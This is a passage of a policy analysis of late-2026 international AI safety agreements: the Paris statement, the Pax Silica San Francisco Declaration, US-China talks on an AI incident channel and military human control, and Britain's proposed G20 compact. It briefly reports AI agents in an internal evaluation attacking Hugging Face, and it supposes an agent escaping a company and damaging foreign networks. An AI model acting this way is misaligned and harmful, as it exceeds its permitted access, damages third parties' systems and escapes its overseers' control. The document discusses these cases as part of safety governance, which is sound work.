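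It is less clear whether Britain signed. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the meeting and thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation, but this does not prove that he signed. The safest count is therefore six signatories, though others can still sign.

Japan refused despite taking the danger seriously. At the meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called loss of control a new security challenge and said international cooperation was indispensable. She also said there could be various approaches to oversight and Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. Governments can agree about the risk, as most participants in Paris seem to, and still disagree about who should supervise the companies.

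### What the signatories promised

The Paris statement has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to hacking, weapons and loss of control. They also promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. If they do this, outsiders could compare two companies' tests directly, which is now very difficult because companies define "High" and "Critical" differently.

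The second part is about responsibility. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This is the most useful clause in the text, because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal evaluation. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments recognise a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

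The third part, on warnings, is weaker than news reports suggested. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but they agree only to recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments make a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's own version, includes the reference to verification that is missing from the Canadian copy. The Canadian government first posted its copy about an hour before the French one appeared, so it may well have used an earlier draft.

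Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This requires nothing of a company in a country without such standards. Stanciuc notes that the statement contains no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA objected that it has no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that the promises would never work without regulators to follow up on them.

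### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration comes from Pax Silica, an initiative that American officials launched in December 2025 to reduce what they called "coercive dependencies". VOA (2026) explains the term as reliance on suppliers who could use their position to pressure other countries.

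The declaration's signatories agree to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. They also want to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. Anews reports that they will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security.

If we count the six governments on the Canadian list, no government signed both texts.

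| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Only the Paris statement | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the San Francisco Declaration | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Both | None |

The Jaccard overlap is therefore 0 out of 16. Using the Dutch list would raise it to 2 out of 17, or 12%, because Japan and Britain would appear in both groups. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join the San Francisco Declaration the following week. Counting them and using the Canadian list would make the overlap 1 out of 19, or 5%.

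This shows that Washington's partners can agree on supply without agreeing on safety. It doesn't prove that the two groups disagree about safety, since Australia and Singapore signed in San Francisco and had also endorsed the September leaders' call for mandatory testing. Many governments probably signed whichever text their closest partner was promoting.

Supply rules and safety rules also burden different parties. A rule against smuggling mainly hurts people outside the group, and it gives members more secure supplies and a better chance of buying American chips. A demanding safety rule would fall mostly on American companies, because five of the leading developers are American. The United States therefore has more reason to lead on supply than on safety. For a similar reason, its agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear exports didn't extend to conventional arms.

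Governments could still use chip supply to enforce safety. Members of Pax Silica could refuse chips to data centres whose customers skip agreed tests, and the threat would be serious if the Netherlands joined, since ASML's machines are so hard to replace. The working group on security could also help companies protect model weights from theft, which most of them have promised to do. But in the published accounts of the declaration, the signatories don't make access to chips depend on how carefully anyone tests a model.

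The network of institutes is a more promising link between the two groups. Six of its ten founding members signed in San Francisco and two signed in Paris. The Paris signatories want to use the network to make evaluation results comparable, and the United States could take part in that work without signing their statement.

### Washington and Beijing from September to November

The United States declined to join its partners in Paris in promising warnings of AI incidents, even as it was discussing such warnings with China. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, their governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The U.S. government called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

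The channel appears less settled in later reports than in the announcement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, but that what it would cover and how it would work remained unclear. VOA, summarising Reuters, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed the channel in September, but that it wasn't operating by mid-November. Until it is, the two governments have to rely on direct contact between senior officials.

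In a speech on 10 November, the day after he joined Macron's meeting, Bessent announced that the two sides would use talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems. He also wanted them to share ways of testing advanced models. Both are among the main subjects of the Paris statement, so Washington evidently objects less to them than to a common international framework that would also apply to its companies.

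The following week was full of friction:

- **15 November:** the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded the next day that Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groups.
- **16 November:** the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented compute.
- **17 November:** Beijing warned that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead.
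- **19 November:** Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen.
- **20 November:** Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

The Chinese government's readout of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. It didn't mention chip restrictions. Bessent is the source for the understanding on military action, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

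| Subject | Government texts | Officials' accounts | State by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Announced in September | Shenzhen talks would work out how to give warnings | Not operating in mid-November |
| Sharing test methods | Nothing specific | Bessent wanted it discussed in Shenzhen | Under discussion |
| Human control | Chinese call for AI to stay under human control | No major military operation without a human | A principle, with no known means of checking it |
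| Rented compute | American rule of 16 November | Bessent considers remote access curtailed | Issued, with its effect unclear until 2027 |

Of the four, only the chip rule imposes legal duties on anyone.

### What "human control" would require

Bessent described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the second version would allow a drone to choose its own target during an operation that an officer had approved.

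Neither version defines involvement. An officer with four seconds to accept a computer's recommendation is involved but has little control over the decision. Other states also can't tell from a missile launch whether a person made the decision. Each government would have to trust the other's account of its command system, and armed forces rarely share details of those systems with anyone.

A narrower precedent dates from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Nuclear use is much easier to define than a major military operation, and matching official texts make it harder for either side to claim later that it had agreed to something else. The Shenzhen understanding would be considerably stronger if Washington and Beijing published the same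 wording for it.

The Shenzhen understanding also may not have changed anyone's plans. Pentagon policy already requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, so the understanding shouldn't be treated as a new restraint on the American military. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic in a dispute partly about limits on autonomous weapons. This is compatible with its policy, since the American government may accept human control and still refuse to let a supplier enforce it.

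### Whether a warning would be sent and believed

The incident channel could do more practical good, if it starts working. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and damaged Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick warning could prevent that.

A government has its own reasons to stay silent, though. Admitting an accident is embarrassing and reveals weaknesses. Let r be the cost of admitting it, q the chance that the other side will notice and blame the government if it says nothing, and E the damage that such a misunderstanding would do. Reporting is worthwhile when

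qE > r.

With E = 100 and r = 5, a government reports an incident if the chance of discovery is above 5%. It would report an attack on foreign networks that had a 50% chance of discovery, but not an agent's takeover of a company's own servers that had a 1% chance. Governments would therefore use the channel to report accidents that had already crossed a border, but would share few of the earlier failures that would help others avoid such accidents.

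The other side also has to believe the warning. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and that Washington always reports accidents. If Washington would also disguise 60% of deliberate attacks as accidents, a warning should raise Beijing's estimate that this attack was accidental only from 50% to 63%. If Washington could disguise only 10% of them, the estimate should rise to 91%. Hard-to-fake technical evidence, such as detailed records of what an agent did, would make it harder to disguise an attack. Shared test methods would also help, because Chinese experts could check whether the model behaves as the Americans claim.

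A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical staff might be less vulnerable to such refusals than one between ministers, because the staff could exchange routine messages before a crisis. This is a good reason to start by using the channel for small incidents and regular drills.

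### Two readings of the Shenzhen talks

On a hopeful view, rivals can share narrow safety rules because they give up little by following them. Events in November provide some support for this. Within five days, Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing threatened to respond, and the two leaders still discussed AI safety. They also met despite spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Bessent argued that human control of military action had "nothing to do with competition". If both governments treat it that way, a dispute over chips needn't end their cooperation on accidents.

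Sceptics reply that the arrangement requires too little of governments to show cohesion. The comparison with nuclear exports supports them. Washington and Moscow shared intelligence, and Moscow cracked down on its own exporters, but neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have done anything comparable on AI. As with the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe, keeping such promises would be little evidence that governments would keep harder ones.

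Trade may also be a stronger motive for the talks than fear of AI. The two governments have a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027 and a framework for US$30 billion of tariff reductions. Their new Board of Trade first met on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture is due to hold its first meeting soon. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier than AI and chips, and that both sides may want to build trust by starting with something easy. AI safety has no such board and still depends on what senior officials arrange between themselves. If the truce ended and the AI talks stopped with it, that would suggest the talks were mainly a way to keep relations calm.

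They also depend on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits are valuable when they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

The hopeful reading explains why the rivals can agree on accidents and military control at all, but the sceptical one describes what they have achieved more accurately, because neither government has given anything up so far. Rules that require no concessions can still be useful. An incident channel that prevented one mistaken retaliation would be worth having even if it did nothing to slow the race. Its first real test will come when a government has to report an accident that embarrasses it.

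Competition is likely to block any agreement more ambitious than sharing warnings about accidents. Bessent told CNBC that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Limiting how fast companies develop AI would put that lead at risk, and so might inspections that exposed how they train their models. Accident warnings wouldn't, so an agreement to share them is more realistic for now.

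### The G20 and Burnham's compact

Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, but as of 4 December they had not yet met. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the presidency to agree on a "Manchester Compact".

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four principles he set out on 30 November. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to see when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting.

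Burnham's urgency comes partly from a letter the institute sent him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. While stressing its uncertainty, the institute also believes that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. By then, Chinese developers will probably have caught up with today's best American models.

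The G20 has an advantage over the Paris meeting because the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea all belong to it. But it usually works by consensus, so each of them has a chance to weaken the text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a report by Politico, describes a plan that has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline suggests the alternative, an agreement among those who accept the principles. There is a recent precedent for going ahead without the United States, which boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. The other members adopted a declaration anyway. But a compact without the United States would have the same gap as the Paris statement.

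Human control is the principle everyone is most likely to accept, since Beijing used similar words after Shenzhen and Bessent endorsed a military version. Independent checking will be the hardest to agree on. China has resisted inspections that could expose its companies' models, and Washington accepts outside auditors at home but has opposed international oversight. If the members keep the principle of human control but drop independent checking, nobody will have the means to find out whether humans are in control.
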